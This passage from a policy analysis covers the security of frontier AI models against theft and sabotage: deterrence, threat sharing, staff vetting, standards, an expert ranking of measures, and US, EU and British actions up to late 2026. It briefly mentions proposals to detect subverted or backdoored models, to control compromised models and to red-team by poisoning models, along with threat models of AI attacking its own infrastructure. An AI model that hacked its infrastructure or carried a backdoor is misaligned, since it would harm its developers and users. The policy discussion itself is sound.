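Under a declared deterrence policy, a government would tell other states how it would respond if they stole or sabotaged important AI assets. The policy would cost little to announce and would target the attackers that companies are least able to stop. But a government can punish only attacks it detects and can trace, and a threat to punish spying severely is hard to believe from a country that also spies. Threatening retaliation for sabotage would also work against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on the prospect of sabotage.

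Shared threat intelligence helps companies spend their money on the right defences. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where frontier developers and security agencies can warn each other about attacks. The centre would be fairly cheap, but a warning is useful only to a company that is willing and able to act on it.

Government vetting could uncover ties to foreign intelligence services that a company can't legally search for. It would also give the government influence over whom a private company employs. After the China Initiative, many scientists would reasonably fear how officials might use that influence. Clear criteria and a right of appeal would make the vetting easier to accept.

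Public money can pay for work that benefits every developer but that no single company has enough reason to fund. Banerjee and Aarne propose new programmes at the government's advanced research agencies to detect subverted models, secure AI infrastructure and control models that may be compromised. They also want intelligence agencies to test companies' defences and private specialists to try to poison frontier models as a test.

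Of these remedies, only mandatory standards stop a company from gaining an advantage by neglecting security. Banerjee and Aarne recommend voluntary standards, which would give willing companies useful guidance but leave the incentives in the table above unchanged. Mandatory standards, however, can go out of date, reward paperwork and burden small companies. Banerjee and Aarne want security requirements to apply only to frontier developers, which would spare small companies most of this burden.

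A sensible division would have AI companies pay for protection against criminals and insiders, which is an ordinary cost of business, and share with governments the extra cost of keeping out the most capable states. One can reasonably argue that companies should pay for all of it, since they are rich and choose to build models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but governments don't usually expect a private company to defend itself against a foreign state alone. Public money should buy something the public can use, such as chip protections available to every developer or better methods for detecting backdoors, because spending it on one company's guarded building would mostly subsidize that company.

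### How experts ranked the options

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues had more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society rank possible measures by importance and, separately, by cost-effectiveness. These were the top six on each list:

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National deterrence strategy | Shared hub of security tools and guidance |
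| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access and do | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | Research on getting AI to write more secure code | Threat models for AI that attacks its own infrastructure |
| 6 | Public-private security partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |

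Only information sharing appears in both columns, which makes it a good place to start. Gekker and colleagues also call for better vetting and more technical standards, but neither made the top ten for importance. It is a little surprising that standards didn't, given the strong incentives to underspend, but the experts may have doubted that anyone yet knows how to write good ones.

Three of the researchers work for Irregular, a security-testing company that could benefit from the red-teaming proposal. Two of them, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded the company and own shares in it, and they disclose that it could also benefit from the proposals on audits, standards and public-private partnerships. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Its business overlaps with the proposals on managing agents' risks and permissions.

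The disclosure does not mention deterrence, and neither company has an obvious stake in it, so the conflicts of interest give little reason to doubt deterrence's top ranking. But with only about 20 experts, small differences in rank probably don't mean much.

### What governments had done by December 2026

The American government has relied mostly on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, decide which models the test should cover and design a voluntary framework for developers. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Executive order promotes public-private cooperation on AI innovation and security*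 (2026) notes that the order highlights insider risks and the protection of American intellectual property.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they hack other systems.
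2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the other three.

According to news reports, the accord does not require companies to protect weights from theft, vet staff or keep out spies. Its controls are meant to stop a company's model from harming others, and only incidentally to prevent theft or tampering. An auditor who examined a model's alignment might discover that someone had subverted it, but could approve every control without checking how easily a thief could copy the weights.

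The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

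Some binding rules exist elsewhere. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law requires SL5, and what the EU's "adequate" standard requires of a company facing a hostile state is open to argument.

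Britain has put public money into AI security research. In November 2024 it launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between government, universities and companies, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries can't make frontier developers safer, but they can lose access to the models when another government tightens its controls. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

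The order was reportedly a response to the models' hacking abilities, not to a theft, but it shows how much a security measure can harm people who had no part in the decision. It could also have weakened allies' security if they had come to rely on those models to find flaws in their own systems.

Building a national frontier model is unrealistic for most of these countries. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier systems. They recommend that other countries negotiate guaranteed access, run models on computers they control, share computing with their neighbours and keep improving basic security. They also suggest publicly downloadable models as a backup, though many of the best are Chinese and may become politically difficult to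 use.

Letting countries run models in their own data centres conflicts with keeping the weights in a few heavily guarded buildings. If an American company let an ally do this with its best closed model, it would have to send the weights abroad, which would give thieves another site to attack. The ally would probably have to pay for security that matches the company's or accept a less capable model.
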